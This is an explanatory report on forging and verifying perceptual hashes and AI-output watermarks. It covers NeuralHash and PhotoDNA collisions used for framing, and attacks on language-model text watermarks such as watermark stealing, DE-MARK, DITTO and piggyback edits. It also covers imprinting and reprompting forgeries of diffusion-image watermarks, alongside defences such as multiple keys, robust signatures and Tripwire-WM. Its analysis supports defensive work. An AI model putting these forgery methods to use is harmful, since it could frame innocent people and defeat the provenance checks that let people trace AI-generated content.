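Online services use perceptual hashes mainly to find copies of known child sexual abuse images. Organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) compute hashes of images they have confirmed as illegal, and a service compares the hash of each upload with the list. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an analysis of companies' transparency data, found that nearly all the organisations it surveyed scan uploads this way, typically with Microsoft's PhotoDNA. A PhotoDNA hash is 1,152 bits long, and two pictures match if their hashes are within a set distance of each other. Apple's NeuralHash produces a hash of only 96 bits, and two pictures match only if their hashes are identical.

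There are far more possible pictures than hashes, so some innocent pictures must share a hash with a listed one. Since similar-looking pictures get similar perceptual hashes, someone with a copy of the hash function can gradually change a picture so that its hash approaches a chosen one. Researchers call any two different-looking pictures with the same hash a collision, but a collision is only useful for framing if one of the pictures is on the list.

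Apple announced in August 2021 that it would use a hash function called NeuralHash to check photographs on users' devices as they uploaded them to iCloud. People soon found NeuralHash already in the iPhone's software and extracted it. On 18 August, the security blog Schneier on Security reported the first collision, in which two different images have the same hash, in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021). A day later, Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) described two pairs of unaltered pictures with identical hashes in ImageNet, a public image collection. Struppek and colleagues then showed in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) that an attacker with the extracted network could force a collision by slightly changing a picture. Simple edits could also stop a picture from matching its original hash, so NeuralHash was weak against both framing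 and evasion.

Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reports that NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose Apple hasn't disclosed.

In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) produced pictures that matched other pictures' hashes, both for PhotoDNA and for PDQ, a similar function from Meta. PhotoDNA had seemed safer for years, partly because Microsoft kept its workings secret. The researchers concluded that such functions probably aren't robust enough for scanning inside encrypted messaging services.

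Attacks have since become much easier. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, give the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. Using it, they can give a picture exactly the hash they want in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with a success rate at or close to 100%. Earlier attacks took hours on parallel machines and produced only near-matches. They conclude that it is easy to incriminate someone by sending them such a picture. However, whether the recipient gets into trouble depends on what the service does after the hash matches, which the attack doesn't change.

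### How often innocent photographs match by accident

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for accidental collisions among about 200,000 unaltered celebrity portraits. With PhotoDNA's distance threshold at 150, they found one pair of different-looking portraits that matched, and at 175 they found 32 pairs. The lower threshold also missed 24% of matches between pictures that look the same to a human, while the higher one missed 18%. They found collisions in NeuralHash too. Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results, and the PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

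The paper extrapolates to high collision rates, such as 16% for PhotoDNA at the looser setting with 100 million pictures. That is the share of pictures that would match any other picture in the set, whereas a scanning service compares each upload with a list, much as a face search compares one face with a gallery. The portraits form about 20 billion pairs, so the one matching pair at the stricter setting means roughly one false match per 20 billion comparisons. Against a list of a million similar portraits, about one new portrait in 20,000 would match by accident at the stricter setting and one in 600 at the looser one.

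Even these lower rates are far worse than the one in 50 billion that the European Commission has quoted for PhotoDNA. That estimate comes from a 2019 report by one of PhotoDNA's creators, who doesn't explain how he arrived at it. But celebrity portraits are unusually alike, and a test on more varied pictures gave a much lower rate. In its *Security Threat Model Review*, Apple (2021) reported three false matches when it ran NeuralHash on 100 million photographs against NCMEC's list. The rate for a given service depends heavily on what its users upload and how long its list is, so an accuser should ask for a figure measured on that service.

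Regulators have been extending the use of hash matching. In Britain, new rules from the communications regulator Ofcom require more sites, including pornography services, to use it, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. The IWF, or Internet Watch Foundation, is a charity that works to remove such images. The European Union is still negotiating its own law. The member states' position of November 2025 includes voluntary scanning, while the European Parliament wants more targeted detection.

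By 1 December 2026, 594 researchers had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter against indiscriminate scanning of private communications. It describes all widely deployed perceptual hashes as considerably less precise and secure than their makers originally claimed. Bart Preneel, who co-wrote both 2026 studies of PhotoDNA, is the letter's press contact in Belgium, so the letter isn't independent of those studies. But the published attacks support the letter's claim about security.

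### Checks on a hash match

Apple's abandoned design is still a useful model because it put several checks between a match and a report. The first was that Apple's servers could not decrypt anything about an account's matches until the account had about 30. Apple cautiously assumed that one innocent photograph in a million would match. A person with a million photographs would then expect one false match, and if matches are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is far below one in a trillion. Matches are probably not independent within a burst of near-identical shots, because a perceptual hash that gets one wrong will tend to get the others wrong too.

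A minimum number of matches protects much less against a framer, who only has to make 30 pictures instead of one. If each forgery takes a few minutes, as it now does for PhotoDNA, all 30 take a few hours at most. Delivering them is harder. One of the press reports collected in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) notes that the attacker would need access to NCMEC's hashes and then have to smuggle all the pictures onto the target's phone. Victims may do part of this themselves. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* mentions a scheme that manipulated users of the chat service Discord into posting a specific image.

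Apple also kept the list of hashes secret so that attackers wouldn't know which hashes to match. But as the blog Educated Guesswork points out, anyone who has a listed image and the hash function can compute its hash. The list could also leak. To guard against a corrupt or mistaken list, Apple included only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had submitted independently. This would have stopped one government from quietly adding a political image, but not two governments working together.

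The next check was a second perceptual hash, which Apple planned to run on its own servers. A picture tuned to fool NeuralHash would probably not match under the second hash, unless attackers obtained that function and tuned the picture to fool both. PhotoDNA shows that such a function may not stay secret. Services that already use PhotoDNA could also add a second hash, which should have a different design.

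Finally, Apple's employees would have looked at the matching pictures before anyone reported the user. This is the best protection against forged matches, since a reviewer can see that a picture is harmless whatever its hash. But it lets strangers look at private photographs, and the low-resolution copies Apple planned to use could make borderline cases hard to judge. Delay can also do harm if a service suspends the account before reviewing it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that users may lose access to their data while they wait, and that their reputation may suffer even if the service restores the account.

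Reviewing a matched image doesn't help when it is real abuse material and someone other than the account's owner uploaded it. In 2024, specialist prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people referred to them had done nothing wrong, as Vera Wilde reports in Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (2026). Criminals had hijacked their social media accounts and posted abuse material from them. The hijackers may or may not have cared who got the blame, but they didn't need hash collisions. A second hash would also have matched, and a reviewer would have confirmed that the images were illegal. To catch such cases before they reach a prosecutor, a service has to check who was using the account, for example by looking for a login from a new device or a password reset shortly before the upload.

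## Choosing a text watermark that resists forgery

In most published attacks on text watermarks, forgers collect thousands of texts from the model and learn to imitate the pattern, without stealing the key. A company choosing a watermark therefore has to consider how well it resists forgery by people who have studied the model's output.

### What the green-list test measures

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the green-and-red design, usually called a green-list watermark, the model scores every token before choosing the next one, and the software adds a bonus to the scores of the green ones. The bonus often leads to a green token being chosen when several tokens would fit about equally well, but it changes little when only one fits, as in the middle of a famous quotation. Predictable text therefore carries a weak mark.

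Call the green share of the vocabulary γ, the length of the text T and the number of green tokens g. A text that has nothing to do with the key should contain about γT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detector calculates how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and the detector counts 90 green tokens. The expected count is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.12, so z is 40 / 6.12, or about 6.5. A count of 75 would have reached the usual threshold of 4. The p-value, the probability of scoring at least this high by chance, is about one in 30 billion under the normal approximation and about one in 1.5 billion under an exact binomial calculation.

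Both figures apply only to text whose author knew nothing about the watermark. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, call this guarantee soundness and point out that it doesn't cover anyone who has seen watermarked text or tried the detector. A forger has usually done at least one of these, so the p-value doesn't apply to them. It also may not apply to an honest writer who reworks a model's answer and keeps some of its phrases.

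### How often forgeries pass

The easiest way to forge a watermarked text is to change a few words of a genuine one. Pang and colleagues described this "piggyback" attack in 2024. The text in the example has 15 more green tokens than detection requires, and inserting "not" in a sentence would remove at most one or two. Gloaguen and colleagues note, however, that the model has to write most of the text, so the attacker can't use the attack for topics the model refuses to discuss, and that every new forgery needs a new genuine text. The line between honest editing and forgery is also hard to draw.

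Other attackers learn the watermark's pattern and then write whatever they like. In 2024, Jovanović and colleagues published an influential attack of this kind, called watermark stealing. It compares how often tokens follow each other in watermarked and ordinary text, and infers which tokens are probably green. The table shows how this attack and two later ones performed in tests with a false-positive rate of about 1%.

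| Attack and watermark | What the attacker had | Forgeries that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing, green list (tested by Aremu and colleagues) | 10,000 marked texts and a copy of the provider's model | 79%, counting only harmful texts |
| Stealing, green list (tested by Li and colleagues) | A collection of 30,000 texts | 0–1% |
| DE-MARK, green list (tested by Li and colleagues) | About 20,000 queries and the model's token scores | 98–100% |
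| DITTO, green list | 10,000 marked texts and a small open model | 70–99% |
| DITTO, SynthID, creative writing | The same | 84–89% |
| DITTO, SynthID, book reports | The same | 6–13% |

The two results for stealing are far apart, probably in part because the tests used different bonuses. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) used a bonus of 4, while Li and colleagues used 2. A larger bonus makes the mark easier to detect, but it also makes the pattern stand out more in the forger's samples. Gloaguen and colleagues chose 4 for their hardest setting so that the attack would succeed often. A forgery rate measured at one setting may therefore be badly wrong for another. The number of samples also matters. With 100 or fewer, the attackers in Aremu and colleagues' test succeeded at most 9% of the time.

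DE-MARK, by Chen and colleagues, queries the model about individual tokens. In Li and colleagues' tests, the detector accepted DE-MARK's forgeries more often than genuine watermarked texts, of which it caught only 56% to 80%. But only 47% to 64% of the forgeries both passed and met a modest standard of quality. Making 100 forgeries took 11 to 12 hours, not counting preparation. Li and colleagues compared six watermarks for resistance to removal but tested forgery only on the green-list scheme, so their results don't show which of the six is hardest to forge.

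Hiding the token scores doesn't help much. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of DE-MARK that doesn't need them, and 82% to 96% of its forgeries passed. The paper's own attack, also called DITTO, needs neither the scores nor any knowledge of how the watermark works. It works because a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark. The success rate was lower, at 43% to 55%, when the imitated model came from a different family than the attacker's.

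DITTO also worked on SynthID, Google's text watermark, which picks tokens through a keyed tournament instead of a green list. But the results for book reports don't support An and colleagues' conclusion that DITTO can imitate artificial statistical patterns in general. Of the forged SynthID reports, 13% and 6% passed, compared with 9% and 7% of reports with no watermark. A false-positive rate of 1% is also lenient, and at a stricter threshold of z = 4, more than half of the forged green-list book reports that imitated the larger model would have failed. Even so, *RLSpoofer* (2026), which describes a tool for testing watermarks without access to their detectors, also reports broad success at forgery.

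In the earlier example, the chance of a framing attempt is 0.2% and the detection rate is 99%. If 98% of attempts succeed, a z-score of 6.5 is only about 500 times more probable when the accusation is true than when it is false, which is much weaker evidence than a figure of one in 1.5 billion implies.

### Testing whether a watermarked text is forged

A provider can keep its existing watermark and examine suspicious texts more closely. Gloaguen and colleagues' test relies on the forger's incomplete knowledge of the watermark. Forgers can learn which tokens are green after a phrase only if that phrase appeared in their samples, so they can pick green tokens fairly reliably after common phrases but have to guess after rare ones. Forged text therefore tends to have more of its green tokens after common phrases, whereas the genuine software has the key and can favour green tokens after any phrase.

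For each token in the text, the provider records whether it is green and how common the surrounding phrase is in a large collection of ordinary writing. The provider then calculates the correlation between the two. The collection stands in for the forger's samples, which the provider doesn't have.

Genuine text has a slight negative correlation of its own, because common phrases are often predictable and the bonus has little effect there. To allow for this, the provider has its own model write a new watermarked continuation from the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text. If the correlation in the suspicious text differs enough from that in the new text, the provider concludes that the suspicious text is forged.

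The table shows how many forgeries the test caught when set to wrongly flag about 1% of genuine texts as forgeries. "Context" is the number of preceding tokens that determine the green list. Distillation means training a model on watermarked text and having it write the forgery directly.

| Attack | Context | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
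| Stealing | 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Stealing | 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Distillation | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

For a long text, the test catches 93% of forgeries, which cuts the forgery rate to about a fourteenth, but it wrongly rejects 1% of genuine texts. For a text of 200 tokens, like the one in the example, the test is nearly useless against stealing, because it caught only 2% to 7% of forgeries with a context of two tokens. A provider can join several short texts, but only if it has good reason to think they come from the same source.

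The test has no guaranteed success rate. It assumes that the key hasn't leaked and that the forger learned from a limited set of samples. When the forger collected nine times as many samples, the share of 1,000-token forgeries that the test caught fell only from 94% to 87%, at a stricter setting that misjudged only 0.1% of genuine texts. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that a forger who adapts their queries to what they still need to learn could avoid leaving traces. DE-MARK may come close to this, but the team didn't test it or DITTO.

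Honest editing doesn't cause many false alarms. When the researchers paraphrased genuine watermarked text or mixed in up to 20% human writing, the test's false alarm rate stayed close to its target. This tolerance protects ordinary users, but it also makes the test unlikely to catch a piggyback forger, whose text is mostly genuine.

The provider also has a conflict of interest. Only someone with the key can run the test, and a provider accused of producing an abusive text would prefer to find that the text was forged. An independent examiner would need both the key and the model.

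### Choosing one of several keys at random

Aremu and colleagues make the forger's samples less useful by having the provider pick one of several secret keys at random for each response. The detector tries every key and accepts the text as genuine only if exactly one matches. If none match, the text isn't the provider's, and if two or more do, someone has probably tampered with it. A forger who can't tell which samples belong to which key learns a mixture of the patterns, so the forged text often matches several keys.

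If there are r keys, and a forged text triggers each of them independently with the same probability p, the probability that it triggers exactly one is

r · p · (1 − p)^(r−1)

A forger does best by making p equal to 1/r, which gives a success rate of (1 − 1/r)^(r−1). With four keys this is 0.75³, or 42%, however many samples the forger collects. Adding keys hardly improves the guarantee, since the forger's maximum success rate is still 39% with eight keys and never falls below about 37%.

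Real forgers did much worse than that, because they couldn't control p so precisely. With four keys, the share of forgeries made by stealing that were both harmful and accepted fell from 64–87% to 15–26%. For distillation, it fell from 74–82% to 1–6%. In a separate test of stealing with a larger model, it fell to 6–12% with eight keys.

The calculation no longer applies if the forger can sort the samples by key. When the researchers gave an attacker 5,000 labelled samples for each of four keys, 65% of the forgeries succeeded, not far below the rate for a single key. When attackers had to sort the samples without labels, 62% of forgeries succeeded against a watermark with a fixed green list and 45% against one whose list changes with the context. A watermark for this defence should therefore not use a fixed green list.

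Most of the other drawbacks of using several keys are small. More keys mean more chances of an accidental match, so each key needs a higher threshold. At an overall false-positive rate of 1%, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, the threshold for a 200-token text is 68 green tokens with four keys and 65 with one. In the tests, the detector missed 3% of genuine texts with four keys and none with one, and paraphrasing removed the mark about as often with four keys as with one. But a 1% false-positive rate is far too high for accusing anyone, and a stricter threshold needs a stronger mark or a longer text.

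The detector also has to stay private. If a quarter of forgeries pass, a forger who can check each attempt needs four tries on average. A forger without access has to publish forgeries untested, and any that trigger two keys may alert the provider to the whole campaign. An honest user can also trigger two keys by pasting together parts of two responses, so Aremu and colleagues recommend reporting such a result as needing review, without accusing anyone of forgery.

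Using several keys doesn't protect against piggyback forgery, because a genuine response with a few changed words is still detected with the one key that the provider used to write it.

### Hiding a digital signature in the text

Anyone who holds the detector's keys can still forge the mark under either of these defences. Digital signatures avoid this problem, so earlier researchers hid them in generated text, but any edit to the signed passage broke them. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) identified this as the main weakness of such schemes and called for signatures that tolerate small changes, which Lin and colleagues have since constructed.

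Their scheme works on blocks of text of equal length:

1. The model writes the first block normally.
2. The software computes a property-preserving hash of the block. This is a short code that people can later compare with the code of another block to find out whether the two blocks differ in only a few places.
3. The software signs the hash with the provider's private key.
4. As the model writes the second block, the software steers its choices so that the block contains the hash and the signature in hidden form. It then signs the second block, hides the result in the third, and so on.
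5. To check a text, a verifier extracts the hidden hash and signature from each block after the first. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, then compares the hash with that of the preceding block.

The hash does a similar job to a perceptual hash such as PhotoDNA but is much harder to fool. An attacker would have to break a standard cryptographic assumption to find two very different blocks that pass as similar.

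The resulting guarantee is the strongest of the three. Except with negligible probability, a text passes only if it is close to something the model wrote, even if the forger knows the public key and has collected as many responses as they can. However, the guarantee doesn't cover the last block, because no later block holds its signature. This leaves half of a two-block text unprotected.

A piggyback forger could still make small changes, such as replacing a harmless word with a damaging one. Unlike the other two defences, however, this scheme has a version of its hash that lets the verifier reconstruct the original block, so anyone can compare it with the altered one and see which words changed.

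The scheme's main weakness is robustness. It tolerates substitutions, but inserting or deleting a word shifts everything after it, so the block no longer lines up with its hash. Thorough rewording would remove the mark, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that many removal attacks fall outside their guarantee. They describe one version with a secret detection key and one that anyone can check. The public version tolerates fewer changes, and the share of a block that it allows someone to alter shrinks as the blocks get longer.

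The scheme also needs long and fairly unpredictable text. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, so if each token could carry one hidden bit, the signature alone would need 512 tokens. The hash and error correction would need more. The actual number could be higher or lower, because the work is theoretical and Lin and colleagues report no experiments with real models. The provider must also keep the private key safe.

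### Which watermark suits which use

A company that only wants to keep its own model's output out of its training data can use an ordinary green-list watermark. Lin and colleagues point out that mistakenly discarding a few human texts does little harm. A forger would also have little to gain.

For a provider handling complaints about abusive text, several random keys and a private detector are probably the best choice today. They work with existing watermarks and add little computation. A match isn't proof, since up to a quarter of forgeries still passed in the tests with four keys. If the disputed text has at least 1,000 tokens, Gloaguen and colleagues' test can add evidence. The test needs no change to the watermark, so a provider that has kept the key and the model can also use it on texts from years ago.

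A court or a newspaper that wants to check an attribution for itself needs a public key. If the text will stay in its original file, the provider can attach an ordinary digital signature, which is simpler and more reliable than a watermark. Lin and colleagues' scheme would suit text that people copy and lightly edit, once someone has shown that it works at practical lengths. (Watermarks that name an individual user need further protection, because the provider itself might frame the user.)

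None of these schemes strongly resists forgery while also allowing public checking, working on short texts and surviving thorough rewording. Surviving rewording is the hardest to combine with the rest. Shen and colleagues traced part of the problem to the number of preceding tokens that the watermark depends on and, according to *PASA* (2026), proposed adding redundancy to strengthen it against both removal and forgery. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who reads the published design and chooses the easier attack, removing marks that are hard to learn and forging those that survive rewording. Every existing watermark in the paper's comparison failed. The paper's own design takes its key from the grammar of the previous sentence, which rewording changes less than the words themselves. It still lost about half of its signal, while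 the best alternative lost two thirds.

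## Checking image watermarks and signed image records

A forger can fake some image watermarks with one marked picture and a freely available image model, while most forgers of text watermarks need thousands of samples. The difficulty of forging an image watermark depends largely on where the company hides the mark and whether its detector compares the mark with what the picture shows.

### Marks in the pixels and marks in the noise

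Some image watermarks change the pixels of a finished picture too slightly for people to notice. Google's image watermark works this way, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). One neural network adds the mark and another checks for it.

The other family of methods adds the watermark before the picture exists. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. The noise is a list of random numbers (16,384 in the openly available Stable Diffusion 2.1). Watermarking software uses a secret key to choose these numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. To check a picture, the owner runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern.

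Researchers disagree about whether it is better to mark an image during generation or to change its pixels afterward. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* that marks made during generation are more secure and resilient. Wang and colleagues add that an invisible change to the pixels is easily removed when a diffusion model redraws the picture. Gowal and colleagues chose to change the pixels because one mark then works for all of Google's models, and because running a diffusion model backwards to detect a mark is slow. They also tested their mark against some weaker redrawing attacks. Most of this argument is about removal, but forgers have succeeded against both kinds of mark.

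### Why a mark in the noise can move to another picture

Early noise watermarks used the same pattern in every picture, so an attacker could recover it by averaging many pictures. Newer schemes, such as the PRC watermark and Gaussian Shading++, make a new pattern for each picture. Researchers call these marks undetectable, meaning that nobody can detect them without the key.

Anyone with a similar diffusion model can run it backwards, without the watermark key, to estimate the noise behind a marked picture. The estimate includes the mark, even though they can't read it. Because the same noise can lead to many different pictures, depending on the prompt, a forger can use the estimate to copy the mark into a new picture.

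*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller et al., 2025) describes two ways to exploit this. Reprompting produces a new picture of the forger's choice that carries the mark. Imprinting adds the mark to an existing picture, such as a news photograph, without visibly changing it. Both need only one marked picture and a substitute for the owner's model.

Wang and colleagues repeated the attacks on the two newer schemes, with detectors set to a false-positive rate of at most one in a million. When the forger had a copy of the owner's model, the detectors accepted 92% to 97% of reprompted pictures and 99% to 100% of imprinted ones. When the forger used an older model instead, the detectors still accepted 69% to 87% of reprompted pictures and nearly all imprinted ones.

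Choosing one of several keys at random doesn't help here, because the forger copies a single genuine mark made with a single key. That defense helps against forgers who learn a text watermark from many samples.

### Storing a description of the picture in the noise

A better defence is to tie the mark to what the picture shows. An earlier scheme called SemBind scrambles the mark with a code computed from the picture's content, so the mark is usually unreadable on an unrelated picture. The detector then treats the forgery like any unmarked picture, so the owner doesn't find out that someone tried to forge the mark.

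Tripwire-WM, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, also reports the attempt. It uses the fact that every number in the starting noise has a sign and a magnitude. The number −0.8, for example, has a minus sign and a magnitude of 0.8. The PRC watermark and Gaussian Shading++ use only the signs, so Tripwire-WM stores a description of the picture in the magnitudes:

1. The software gives the picture a serial number and writes it into the signs with the secret key.
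2. It uses the serial number and the key to generate a reference magnitude for each position, and the model makes a draft picture from the result.
3. A neural network reduces the draft to a 128-bit code that describes its content. Pictures made from the same prompt get similar codes.
4. The software adds enough redundancy to spread the code over all 16,384 positions, then scrambles it with random bits derived from the key.
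5. Where the scrambled bit is 0, the software keeps the reference magnitude. Where it is 1, the software swaps it for its mirror image, described below.
6. The model makes the final picture from the altered noise.

The draft is necessary because the description has to be in the noise before the final picture exists.

Let F(a) be the share of random magnitudes that are smaller than a. The mirror image of a is then

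F⁻¹(1 − F(a))

A magnitude at the 10th percentile, about 0.13, becomes one at the 90th, about 1.64, and vice versa. This swap leaves the overall distribution of the random magnitudes unchanged, so the noise still looks ordinary to anyone without the key. In the tests, marked pictures did not differ significantly from unmarked ones on standard measures of image quality.

A forger who moves the noise to another picture also moves the description. The detector might then find a valid mark on a photograph of a riot, but with a description of a bowl of fruit.

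### Four verdicts

| Verdict | What the detector found | Accepted as the model's work? | Alert to the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | A mark and a description that fits the picture | Yes | No |
| Unwatermarked | No mark | No | No |
| Unverified | A mark, but a description too damaged to read | No | No |
| Forged | A mark with a description of something else, or with replaced magnitudes | No | Yes |

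To decide whether a description fits a picture, the detector computes a likelihood ratio from the 128 bits. Suppose one bit differs between a draft and its final picture 10% of the time, but between unrelated pictures half the time. The detector multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, if the bit agrees and by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, if it disagrees. Disagreement on a reliable bit therefore counts heavily against a match.

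Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.5% of genuine, unprocessed pictures with a readable description would pass. On the same prompts, 1.4% of unrelated pictures also passed, because many pictures have broadly similar subjects.

An unreadable description can mean that someone heavily blurred or compressed a genuine picture, or that a forger destroyed the description to avoid an alert. To tell the two cases apart, the detector averages each reference magnitude with its mirror image. This average is the same whether the software used the magnitude or its mirror image, so the magnitudes in a genuine picture still correlate with it after heavy processing. If the correlation is missing, the verdict is Forged.

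### How well Tripwire-WM works

The table shows how often detectors accepted forgeries from an attacker with a copy of the owner's model. The ranges cover the two underlying watermarks. The MS-COCO prompts are captions from a collection of everyday photographs, and the SDP prompts are ones that people wrote for Stable Diffusion.

| Defence | Imprinting, MS-COCO | Reprompting, MS-COCO | Imprinting, SDP | Reprompting, SDP |
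|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | 95.6–96.9% | 100% | 92.2–94.7% |
| SemBind | 17.0–55.0% | 16.9–46.2% | 9.0–43.0% | 38.2–61.4% |
| Tripwire-WM | 0% | 1.4–1.8% | 0% | 11.3–13.4% |

Tripwire-WM is clearly better than SemBind, but each measured forgery rate of zero comes from only 100 attempts, because imprinting is slow. The true rate could be as high as 3%.

The SDP results are probably a better guide to real use than the MS-COCO results, because the network that writes the descriptions was trained on captions more like those in MS-COCO. On SDP, forgers also did better when the new picture resembled the original. The detector accepted 4% of reprompted forgeries among the least similar tenth of prompt pairs and 24% to 27% among the most similar tenth. The descriptions can distinguish a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, so a forgery that shows the same scene with a different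 person passes. This is a serious gap if the accusation depends on who is in the picture.

After blurring, compression and several other changes, the detector still accepted at least 85.5% of genuine pictures and wrongly flagged at most 1% as forged. Some rival methods look for distortions that forgery leaves in the noise. On MS-COCO, one of these flagged only 20% to 24% of reprompted forgeries made with the owner's model, but 97% to 98% of blurred genuine pictures.

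Even so, most of Tripwire-WM's alerts could be false. Suppose a company checks a million genuine pictures and 1,000 reprompted forgeries. At the rates measured on MS-COCO with the PRC watermark, the detector would flag 943 of the forgeries and 4,000 of the genuine pictures, so only 19% of the alerts would be correct. The company should treat an alert as a reason to investigate.

A correct alert also gives the serial number of the picture the forger copied, which may lead to the account that requested the picture. But the account's owner may have only posted the picture online, where the forger found it.

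### What has to stay secret, and what it costs

The owner's image model can be public, but the watermark key and the network that writes the descriptions must stay secret. The forger must also be unable to submit pictures to the detector.

Breaking the key would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, but the secret network has no comparable protection. It builds on three existing image-recognition networks. A forger who guessed one of them got at most 9.2% of forgeries accepted, compared with 60.2% for a forger who guessed all three and 82.6% for one who had the secret network itself. An extra check that lightly redraws the picture and looks for a change in its description stopped all of these forgeries, but the attackers hadn't adapted to it. Wang and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have beaten similar defences.

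Forgers who knew the design but not the secrets also tried to damage the description to keep the detector from raising an alert. They got no more forgeries accepted than before, and the detector still flagged 67% to 98% of their attempts.

Tripwire-WM makes each picture twice, which raises the generation time from 3 to 6 seconds on the graphics processor used in the tests. Checking a picture takes about 20 seconds, nearly all of it spent running the diffusion model backwards. At that speed, one processor would need more than 600 years to check a billion pictures. Tripwire-WM therefore suits a company investigating disputed pictures much better than a search engine labeling every picture it finds.

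### Attribution by a secret test, without a watermark

SPRINT, the system that attributes pictures of faces to one of 12 generators, also relies on a secret key but adds nothing to the picture, so it can be used on pictures that nobody watermarked, including those from companies that refuse to cooperate. But the verifier needs sample pictures from all 12 generators, and the version described earlier always attributes the picture to one of them, even if it came from somewhere else. Tripwire-WM can report that a picture has no mark, but it works only on pictures made after the owner adopted it.

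SPRINT and Tripwire-WM were tested against different attacks, so SPRINT's lower forgery rate (0.10%, compared with up to 13.4% for Tripwire-WM) doesn't show that it is safer. SPRINT's attackers made small changes to existing pictures and had to guess the key. Tripwire-WM's attackers could copy a genuine mark, an attack with no equivalent against SPRINT because it doesn't use marks.

With both systems, as with most text watermarks, an accused company has to trust whoever holds the secrets or agree on an independent verifier.

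### SynthID at Google's scale

Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames with SynthID. By 19 May 2026 it had marked over 100 billion images and videos, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Other companies use SynthID too. In the post *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners.

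Google's stated threat model includes forgery as well as removal. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible, and their main goal is to make attacks by people without inside access too expensive to carry out at scale. That goal is sensible for labelling billions of pictures, but less reassuring for someone facing one accusation, since a framer may need only one forgery.

They trained the mark to depend on the picture's content, so that a mark taken from one picture is less likely to work on another. This has the same purpose as Tripwire-WM's description, but the paper gives no forgery rate for comparison.

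They also explored keeping a database of embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise pictures, for everything the models generate. The detector could then require a disputed picture to have the right mark and match a stored embedding. A photograph with an imprinted mark should fail the second test, because Google's models never made it. But storage is expensive, so the company would have to delete old entries, and the genuine pictures they belonged to would then fail the test. Accidental matches also become more common as the database grows, as in face searches.

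Google can update its detector at any time, but it can't change the watermarks in pictures that are already public. If an old version of the watermark turns out to be easy to forge, attackers can keep forging it for as long as the detector accepts that version.

### Opening the detector to everyone

On 7 October 2026, Google launched a standalone website for checking files. Kohli (2026) says in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that the site also covers tools from industry partners. *Google opens SynthID detector* (The News International, 2026) reports that the site is free and accepts images, video and audio, and that the partners are OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that support for Apple's models is due "soon".

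Anyone accused of posting an AI-generated picture can now run the check, but a forger can also use it to test forgeries. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries the detector answers per second, though this may not slow a forger who needs only a few dozen tries. People could already check images in Google's Gemini app before the website opened, and had used its verification 50 million times by May 2026.

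The paper also explains how a company can support a published false-positive rate without assuming anything about how scores are distributed. The company keeps a collection of n unmarked pictures and counts how many of them, k, score at least as high as the disputed one. The p-value is then

(k + 1) / (n + 1)

Even if no picture in the collection scores as high as the disputed one, 999 pictures can't support a figure below one in 1,000. A figure of one in a million requires at least 999,999 pictures. The figure also applies only to disputed pictures that resemble those in the collection, which contains no forgeries.

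### Detector errors that may have nothing to do with forgery

Journalists and fact-checkers have found several errors in Google's checking tools. None of their reports shows that anyone forged a watermark, and at least one error came from the software around the detector.

In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. A cabinet member had already posted a version of the same scene in which she looked composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how its journalists asked Gemini to check the White House picture for a SynthID mark. Gemini first said that someone had probably used Google's AI to make or alter the picture, and The Intercept published that finding. A few hours later, Gemini called the picture an authentic photograph and didn't mention SynthID. In the third test, it said SynthID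 showed that the picture was not made with Google's AI.

The picture was almost certainly doctored. Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, said Armstrong hadn't cried, and the White House didn't dispute the change. It is unclear whether Google's software was involved, so the first answer may have wrongly implicated Google. The company said it couldn't reproduce that answer and never explained it. The Intercept couldn't establish whether the first test detected a nonexistent watermark or the later tests missed a real one.

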